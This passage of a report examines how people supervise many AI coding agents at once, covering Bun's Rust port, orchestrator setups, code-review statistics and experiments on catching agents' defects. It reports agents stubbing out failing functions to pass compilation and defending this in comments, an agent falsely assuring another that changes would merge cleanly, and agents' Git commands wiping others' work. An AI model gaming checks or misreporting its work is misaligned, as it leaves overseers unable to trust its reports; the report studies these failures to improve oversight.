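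Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read over both documents and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

The agents worked in about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that assign one task after another. The early tasks were to translate files, and later ones were to fix compiler errors and failing tests. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it wouldn't work, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers started without the first agent's conversation, because Sumner thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted.

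At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. Those 64 agents were far more than one operator could plausibly supervise individually, but Sumner was supervising the four loops. When he found a fault in a loop's output, he had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand, so one correction applied to all later tasks.

The agents got in each other's way within two minutes of starting on the full set of files. They shared one folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside every change not yet committed to the project's history. Another agent ran the command that restores them, and a third command then discarded uncommitted changes. Each command affected the whole folder, including files that other agents were still working on.

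Sumner couldn't give every agent its own worktree, because 64 copies of Bun's repository would have filled the disk. He banned all Git commands except those that commit one specific file, and later split the work across four worktrees. Sixteen agents still shared each worktree, but their work was protected because they could use only those Git commands and each had its own files to translate.

### What the checks caught and missed

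At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for signs of trouble. To review the finished translation, he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions and enforcing the guides. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side, but gives no figure.

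Sumner found one problem by reading the output. He had asked the agents to get all the code to compile, and some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. No automated check had caught this, because the agents were cheating to pass the check they had been set. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

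Most of the assurance came from Bun's test suite. The team had written it in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On Debian, a version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

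| Check | What it examined | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Whether the code followed Rust's rules | Empty stand-ins for functions |
| Two reviewing agents per change | Whether the Rust code matched the Zig code and the guides | A temporary value that nobody replaced |
| Test suite | How Bun behaved in the situations the tests covered | 19 known regressions |

A regression is something that worked before a change but not after it. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, and that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that call in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs it only in the version developers use for testing. The call was therefore missing from the version users get, and a feature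 that updates web pages while a developer edits them broke for some users.

The temporary value controlled how Bun reserved memory for long file names. The Zig code reserved space in blocks of 2,048, but the translation used blocks of 64, with a comment marking the number as a stand-in until a later phase. The smaller blocks lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The comment was visible, but a reader had to know where to find it among more than a million new lines.

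In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) objects to relying on the tests this much. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but his technical point deserves an answer. He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust if it had missed so many in the Zig code.

A port only has to make the new program do what the old one did, so a bug that both versions share doesn't make the port a failure. But the tests also missed new bugs, as the 19 regressions show, so Kelley is right that passing them didn't show the code was correct. Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on whether a review by another agent counts. The reviewers were also Claude, so a misunderstanding that led one agent to write a bug could easily have led two others to approve it.

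Sumner merged the code into the main project before he was confident enough to release it as a finished version, which left time to find regressions. The team added more security reviews and a tool that continuously feeds random input to Bun's parsers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, looked inside Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms that many people are running the new code, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

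Others may not be able to repeat the method. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists what it takes: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He also reports that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning while Sumner's team got some sleep. They could work unsupervised because the compiler listed the errors and showed whether each fix worked.

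### An orchestrator between the person and the agents

Oskar Groth makes Mac apps at Cindori, his one-person company. Unlike the work on Bun, his has no single end point. On a normal day, he had one agent fixing a bug, another building a feature, and others working on the website and marketing. He copied bug reports from the customer-support conversation into coding conversations, and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code so their work wouldn't overlap.

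In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Groth explains how he handed this coordination to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, follows it up and reports to the person. He began in late August, when coding tools had gained the ability to let one agent session start others and send them messages. His system now has several layers:

- An "owner" agent is responsible for one outcome, such as a bug fix, and works in its own worktree.
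- A separate agent, which starts fresh, reviews the owner's code.
- An orchestrator for each product or area, such as customer support, assigns work to the owners and brings Groth their questions.
- A company-wide orchestrator sends new work to the right area, chases anything that has stalled, and gives Groth a summary every morning of what needs him.

Groth can now give instructions and answer questions in one place. He no longer has to check a dozen conversations to notice when one is stuck, which the Microsoft interviewees and the drone operators tended to miss. The orchestrators also have information about several agents' work, so they can warn of overlap that no single owner could detect.

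Groth's wallpaper app, Backdrop, received 363 commits (saved sets of changes) between January and early September, and 2,028 in two weeks after he moved the system to a newer model at the end of September. Groth says he used to work for a day or more before committing, so part of the increase comes from cutting the work into smaller pieces. Commit counts also don't measure whether the apps got better.

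The figures show how little Groth can have read. Another app, Sensei, had 662 pull requests merged in five days, about 132 a day. If he had spent eight hours a day only reviewing them, he would have had less than four minutes for each. He writes that he is now the bottleneck.

An orchestrator also determines what the supervisor learns. If she looks through the sessions herself, she can find problems that no agent has recognised, but if she reads a summary, she depends on an agent having noticed the problem, considered it important and described it properly. With two layers of orchestrators, this has to happen more than once. If each layer passes on 90% of what she would have wanted to know, she receives 81% of it, and nothing in the summary shows what is missing.

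In the online shop, the owner of the cache might report that price look-ups are faster, the owner of the bulk function might report that sales now work, and both might report that all tests pass. If the orchestrator condensed this to "both pricing tasks finished", the summary would be accurate, but the developer would have no reason to ask about stale prices. If the first report also included the new rule that every price change must clear the cache, the orchestrator could compare it with the second report and raise the conflict. The orchestrator is better placed to do this than either owner, as long as the reports include design decisions as well as results.

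Groth can still open any session and see the tasks and changes on GitHub, but having access to the details doesn't mean knowing when to look at them. ParallelPilot's users, too, felt much more aware of their agents but hardly more in control.

### Checking goals instead of reading summaries

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) presents a design that is meant to show the supervisor when to look. Its orchestrator also hides most of the detail, but the design adds a separate check of the results against goals the supervisor has approved.

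In the example, a user requests a trip to San Francisco, and the orchestrator divides the request into goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The user can correct these goals before anything else happens. The software turns each goal into testable conditions, such as a confirmed ticket for under $400, then assigns the work to specialised agents and tests their results as they come in. If the flight arrives too late for an evening show, the display highlights the two conflicting goals and offers repairs, with the predicted risk and cost of each. Only the affected agents pause while the user decides.

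The verifier reports whether a goal has been met and also calculates a score:

score = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ (lambda) sets how much the preferences count. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the trip has four requirements and two preferences. A plan that misses the show, which is a requirement, but satisfies everything else scores 3/4 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1.25. A plan that meets all four requirements and neither preference scores 4/4 + 0 = 1. The first plan scores higher even though it fails a requirement, so a supervisor who looked only at the score would choose the wrong plan. The separate report on whether the goal has been met prevents this mistake, and it should always stay on the supervisor's display, even when space is short.

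Zhou bases the case for orchestrators on earlier research, which found that the effort of directing agents individually grows at least in proportion to their number, and that users preferred working through an orchestrator. But people can prefer an arrangement that leaves them less informed, and Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users.

Like the checklist in Ye and colleagues' dashboard, the design can't flag a conflict that nobody thought to include. A developer who wrote the condition "a returning customer sees the sale price" would already have understood most of the problem. Still, writing conditions in advance makes her think about how the parts fit together while she isn't busy answering agents.

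### What happened to review at one company

Groth had no colleagues to review his agents' code. In most companies, a second developer reads a pull request before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

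The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
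| Share that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, which makes it easy to overlook how much the number of unreviewed pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, and the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

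The number of pull requests with written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, but mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. If reviewers had been reading twice as many changes with the same care, they would probably have commented on more of them, though a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely.

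He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The results are therefore compatible both with the AI reviewers doing a good job and with problems accumulating unnoticed.

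The study covers one company, where spending on AI tools was unlimited and developers chose when to adopt them. It recorded how much developers used AI but not how many agents they ran at once. Its findings about review are descriptive, so they can't show that parallel agents in particular caused the change.

Data from public projects suggest a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, to below 30%. The early 2024 share for pull requests in general was around 80%. Because fleet operators already had less of their work reviewed than others did, running agents can account for only part of the difference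 between the two groups.

### Matching the number of agents to the reviewer

Several programmers have concluded from their own experience that human attention is now the bottleneck. *The Conductor Developer* says its author expected the bottleneck to move to design and then to verification as AI got better at coding, but now thinks it is the developer's attention. One reason, according to *Your parallel Agent limit*, is that a supervisor has to judge separately how far to trust each agent. She watches a new session closely, then less closely as it goes well. If she loses track of how reliable a session has been, she has to reread everything it produced.

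*The Orchestration Tax is You* proposes a rule borrowed from computer systems, where a fast producer slows down when a consumer can't keep up. The agents produce changes and the supervisor reviews them, so she should run only as many agents as she can properly review the work of. Suppose her agents finish six changes an hour and she can review two. After eight hours, 32 changes are waiting. She can let the queue grow, stop some agents, or review less carefully. The last is the easiest to do without noticing, and the essay warns of developers who accept an agent's code because they have no attention left to form an opinion.

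These essays offer arguments without measurements, but they fit the reviewers at He and colleagues' company well. Those reviewers kept commenting on three reviews a month while they approved a growing number of changes without comment.

### When automated checks can replace watching

Sumner broke the rule about matching agents to reviewers and still got a working program, because the new version of Bun was supposed to do what the old one did. Anyone unsure whether the Rust code was right could run both versions on the same input and compare the results. The tests already existed, didn't depend on the new code, and could run again after every change without taking much human time.

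New features have no old version to compare with. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team that has nevertheless stopped reading its agents' code. The team supplies specifications and scenarios, and the agents write code and run it against them without human review. The team therefore has to judge the scenarios instead of the code, and the result can only be as good as the scenarios' coverage. In the shop, the existing tests would have protected price look-ups during a port, but they couldn't have covered a sale with the cache switched on, because the developer wrote them before either the sale function or the cache existed.

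Open-ended research is even harder to check automatically. In Kotalwar and colleagues' copper example, the agent smoothed its data and named the wrong century. The researchers could tell because they had a reference answer, which someone investigating a new question doesn't have.

Software can still check parts of such work, for instance whether the code runs, whether the figures in a report match the data, and whether a second agent gets the same result from the same steps. These checks don't show whether smoothing the data was sensible. A person who knows the subject has to judge that, and to do so she must know that the agent smoothed the data.

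An engineer who leaves agents fixing compiler errors overnight can see in the morning how many errors remain, but a researcher with 20 agents investigating 20 questions has to read through the decisions each one made. At half an hour per agent, that takes ten hours. For work like this, the number of agents should depend on how quickly the researcher can review their methods.

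## Whether supervisors find the errors agents make

Limiting the number of agents to what one person can review helps only if that person finds the mistakes. Three recent studies looked at how people check agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a planted mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent had done. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents at work.

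Dissanayake and colleagues' participants worked with one agent at a time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people run three tasks at once in an early round, but the tasks were unrelated, and in later rounds people checked one finished task at a time. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked about agents in general and didn't focus on parallel sessions. These studies show how well people find a mistake in one agent's work when they can give it their full attention. They can't show how often people catch a conflict between two agents' edits, or how much worse people's checking gets when several agents need their attention.

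### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

In each of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent wrote one Python function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could submit the function, it had to pass a set of checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

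Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
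| Add up a member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Kept "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Build a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
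| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied ninefold between tasks, but participants' confidence hardly varied. Eleven of the 12 people given the task with back-to-back classes handed in faulty code. That defect may have been hard to spot because its output looks sensible. If one class runs from 9 to 10 and the next from 10 to 11, the faulty code lists a single booking from 9 to 11, and the room is in use for those two hours.

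Each task had only about 12 people, so the individual rates are rough. The overall 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted, so it isn't an estimate of how many of an agent's ordinary mistakes people find.

### Feeling careful, looking careful and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

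Participants' confidence was almost no indication of how effective their oversight was. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative when compared within the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A supervisor who feels she has checked less thoroughly than usual should probably take that feeling seriously. Her manager would learn little from comparing her rating with a colleague's, because participants who generally rated themselves highly weren't observably more thorough than others.

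Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

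### Checks that could not have exposed the defect

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but many of their extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect.

The function that adds up charges is a good example. It should count approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version treated a refund like a cancellation and left it out. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

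| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

The first test is too simple to reveal anything. The second is a thoughtful test of a real requirement, but the code still passes it. Only the third exposes the defect, because the member should owe nothing. Someone could run the first two tests twenty times with different amounts and grow more confident in the code, even though it overcharges everyone who gets a refund. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code, if she noticed how it handled refunds.

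Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each case:

| How the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misunderstood it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
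| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Some had asked the agent to check its own code or handle unusual cases, but had not worked out what might be wrong. One explained that the tests and required checks had passed, so "I assumed the solution was correct."

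More visible activity doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. In a log of tests and questions, a participant who reran the supplied example five times would look more careful than one who read the code and then ran one good test. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it. The successful participants may have been reading or thinking, which leaves little trace. Eye movements and smartwatch readings didn't reliably separate the two groups either.

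A long review discussion on GitHub can be misleading, since it may contain many instructions to an agent and little evaluation of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that about 26% of people's review comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people.

A visible failure may prompt people to look harder for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. But the second group had only six people, and over the whole session participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. The effect plausibly fades quickly, but this is far from established.

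### A clearer display that left errors undetected

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to help people check an agent's work by changing what the interface showed them. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and writes code. It displays the agent's plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. All participants worked for a large technology company.

In the first round, 12 people ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, collect a website's tuna appetiser recipes in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

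The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. Nobody did the same tasks one at a time, so the study doesn't show how much of this was due to multitasking.

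For the second round, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first round, used the displays to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
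| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may account for some of the differences between displays. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than it shows the price.

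The final interface combined the specification with the full record of the agent's actions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text or screenshot. A list of assumptions below the requirements included, for example, that the family didn't want to bring guests. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. The counts below are calculated from the paper's averages.

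| Measure | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that participants recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants recognised errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't recognise more of them. Accuracy was slightly higher only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been wrongly rejected with the standard display. Participants were also much more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. This is a problem because a supervisor who doubts a wrong answer might still ask someone or check again later.

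The study was small, and its estimates are imprecise. The gain in speed could be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in confidence about wrong answers is only slightly stronger, because it comes from 11 judgments with each display.

The green ticks could explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. The ticks invited automation bias because they looked like an independent check but only repeated the agent's record. ParallelPilot's users likewise noticed more about their agents without feeling much more in control of them.

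Participants also had a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers suggest this may have made results with the two displays more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life, so people might catch fewer errors with either display outside a study.

### When developers plan, watch and review

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They gave agents standing instructions and a list of prohibited actions, then drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned not to "completely go hands-off" because the agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

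The developers rarely watched the agents work. Sometimes they glanced at the log or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. Most of their tasks were small, so they could wait for the result. Developers with longer tasks might watch more.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. They found agents' code harder to review because they hadn't written it. Each time an agent fixed something, they had to review the code again in case the fix had changed anything else.

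*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, so they have to assess agents' actions as they happen. The aquarium task gives this some support. The agent often assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. But watching is also difficult to rely on. Developers reported that agents' explanations didn't always match their actions, and that an agent that had gone wrong often didn't recover when corrected. One developer usually stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started again.

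The developers used shortcuts to get through their reviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything, but didn't measure how many errors developers missed by using them. The two experiments show how each shortcut can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. |
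| Treat passing tests as proof | All of Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects passed the required checks. |
| Skim summaries and changes | The agent's log listed a pizza order that didn't match the cart. |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Beginners fixed only 17% of the silent defects. |

The last shortcut is especially risky because the developer is least likely to notice when it fails. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing their answers can catch a careless mistake by one agent, but both can misunderstand the request in the same way, particularly if it was unclear.

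### Whether better evidence would help

If most people miss defects because they run the wrong test, software could help by showing them a better one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, when participants produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round more of the checks concerned the right requirement, and participants understood the results better. Seeing their earlier mistakes may have taught them where to look, or only made them expect hidden defects.

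The figure of 30 out of 35 probably overstates what such software could achieve. Someone who thinks of testing a charge against an equal refund already suspects that refunds might be a problem, but someone who sees the same result without that suspicion may not realise what it means. An experimenter could check this by showing the result to half the participants and leaving the others to devise their own tests.

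In an experiment reported in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), software showed people specific tests and asked whether the code they wanted should pass them. People who used one version were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly than people without the software. But participants made more mistakes when they had to supply the expected result for an unusual case themselves, and silent defects often involve unusual cases.

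Supervisors also have to judge whether the evidence is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what must be true of a function's result. One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. A faulty AI-written assertion required 1 to appear twice, so a correct function would have failed it.

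The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the faulty ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Written explanations didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did.

Concrete examples may be easier to judge than assertions, though neither experiment compared the two. An assertion is a general rule that people have to work through in their heads, while most people can immediately see the answer to a test of one charge and one refund.

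Someone also has to choose the examples. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests are no longer independent evidence when AI writes both the code and the tests. An agent that has misunderstood refunds could write a test that expects the wrong total. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show what passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested. In the billing task, a note that no check covered refunds would have shown participants where to look without requiring them to trust the agent's answer. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

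A separate agent could also look for bugs and pass its findings to the supervisor. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested this on bugs from real GitHub projects. The top five findings from a review agent running on Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure matters more here because it suggests that such an agent can find many of the bugs that human reviewers miss. The supervisor still has to decide which of the five findings are real.

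### What several agents add

A supervisor of several agents has less time to think of the right test for each. If she has half an hour to check a round of finished work, she has ten minutes per agent with three agents and five with six. Participants who fixed a silent defect took almost 11 minutes on average, including the agent's working time and the time spent on repairs. These figures don't predict how many defects she would miss, since spending longer doesn't guarantee a better test. But rerunning an old example is quicker than working out what could go wrong, so she may do that instead if she has to save time.

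Other differences could help a supervisor responsible for a real product find more errors. She might check more carefully than the participants, some of whom said they checked less because little was at stake. She may also know the code better than they knew a function they had just been given.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes how a team of one person and several AI agents corrected errors while working on X-ray experiments. More than one team member was involved in 59–68% of the corrections. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. This division of work seems sensible, but the study counted only errors that somebody had caught, so it can't show how many the team missed.

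Even a perfect review of each agent's work can miss a defect that exists only in the combination of two agents' edits, such as the online shop's stale price. To find it, the developer has to test the merged program, and she still needs the right test:

| Test on the merged program | Correct price | Price the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Start the sale, then look up the item | 80 | 80 |
| Look up the item, start the sale, then look it up again | 80 | 100 |

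The first test passes because nobody has looked up the item yet, so the cache is empty and the program reads the new price from the database. Like the test with the cancelled charge, it is reasonable but can't expose the defect. The developer is unlikely to think of the second test unless she knows about both agents' changes.

Agents' messages can make such a defect harder to suspect. In one run from Khatua and colleagues' experiment, an agent rewrote part of a program and told the other agent that their changes should merge cleanly. The changes merged without a conflict, but the functions the other agent had added were gone. The program reported an error as soon as it tried to use one of the missing functions, so the defect wasn't silent, but a supervisor who relied on the message and the clean merge would have had no warning before then.

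Xia and colleagues also point out that a failure may appear only when three or more changes are combined, even if every pair works. Eight agents form 28 pairs and another 56 groups of three. One person can't examine that many groups separately, so the developer depends on tests of the fully merged program.

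## What experiments show about training supervisors

Researchers have only begun to study whether training can improve how people work with AI agents. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in March 2026, investigated whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills they need to collaborate better with these agents.

After a course, the developer might know that a clean merge doesn't rule out a conflict. She might also change her habits, for instance by reading both agents' changes before she merges them. She might find more conflicts, or she might only feel better prepared. The shop's customers benefit only if she finds more conflicts, so an experiment that measures her knowledge, habits or confidence gives at best indirect evidence that the course helps them.

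### Meeting a failure during training

Researchers call it an omission error when an operator fails to act on a problem because an automated warning system missed it, and a commission error when she acts on the system's wrong diagnosis.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people have to experience an automated aid's failures to guard against them. Twenty-four people monitored a simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while the researchers only told the others that it might fail.

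Participants who had seen the aid miss faults checked more carefully for faults it hadn't reported and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the other group did and made just as many commission errors. What they learned from one kind of failure didn't carry over to a different failure of the same aid.

With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in commission errors. If the pattern holds for coding agents, a developer who has once found an agent stalled without an alert will check for stalled agents more often, but she may still believe an agent that wrongly reports its change is safe to merge. Training would therefore have to include false reports as well as missing alerts.

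One bad experience with an automated aid can strongly influence an operator. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected operators more than its reliable performance did. This makes a short course with planted failures more promising, but such a course could also make people too suspicious.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Experts are susceptible too. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do for someone supervising several agents.

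These conclusions are more consistent with Bahner and colleagues' results than they first appear. People who practise with a system that nearly always works mostly learn that it works, whereas the participants in Bahner and colleagues' study practised with one that failed. That training also reduced only one kind of error and did not reduce commission errors.

### Practice compared with a warning

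*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that compared two ways of preparing people for an agent's mistakes. Thirty crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants in each crew planned the route and took the photos. The pilot was a researcher in another room following a script, but the participants believed it was a computer program.

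Every crew had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. The researchers varied what happened in them, with ten crews in each group:

- In the control group, the crews learned their tasks and the basic exchange of information.
- In the coordination group, the slides encouraged crews to share essential information, and the pilot demonstrated this in the practice mission. It waited only 20 seconds before sending information or asking for it, instead of 60.
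- In the calibration group, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. During the practice mission, it was slow to respond, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

The crews then flew five 40-minute missions. Over the last four, the researchers introduced three pilot failures, four equipment failures, and one that combined both. In two of the pilot failures, the pilot misunderstood messages and the crew had to keep correcting it. In the third, a simulated hijacking, it flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. The equipment failures cut off displays or messages, so the crew had to find another way to pass on the missing information.

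| Measure, compared with the control group | Coordination training | Calibration training |
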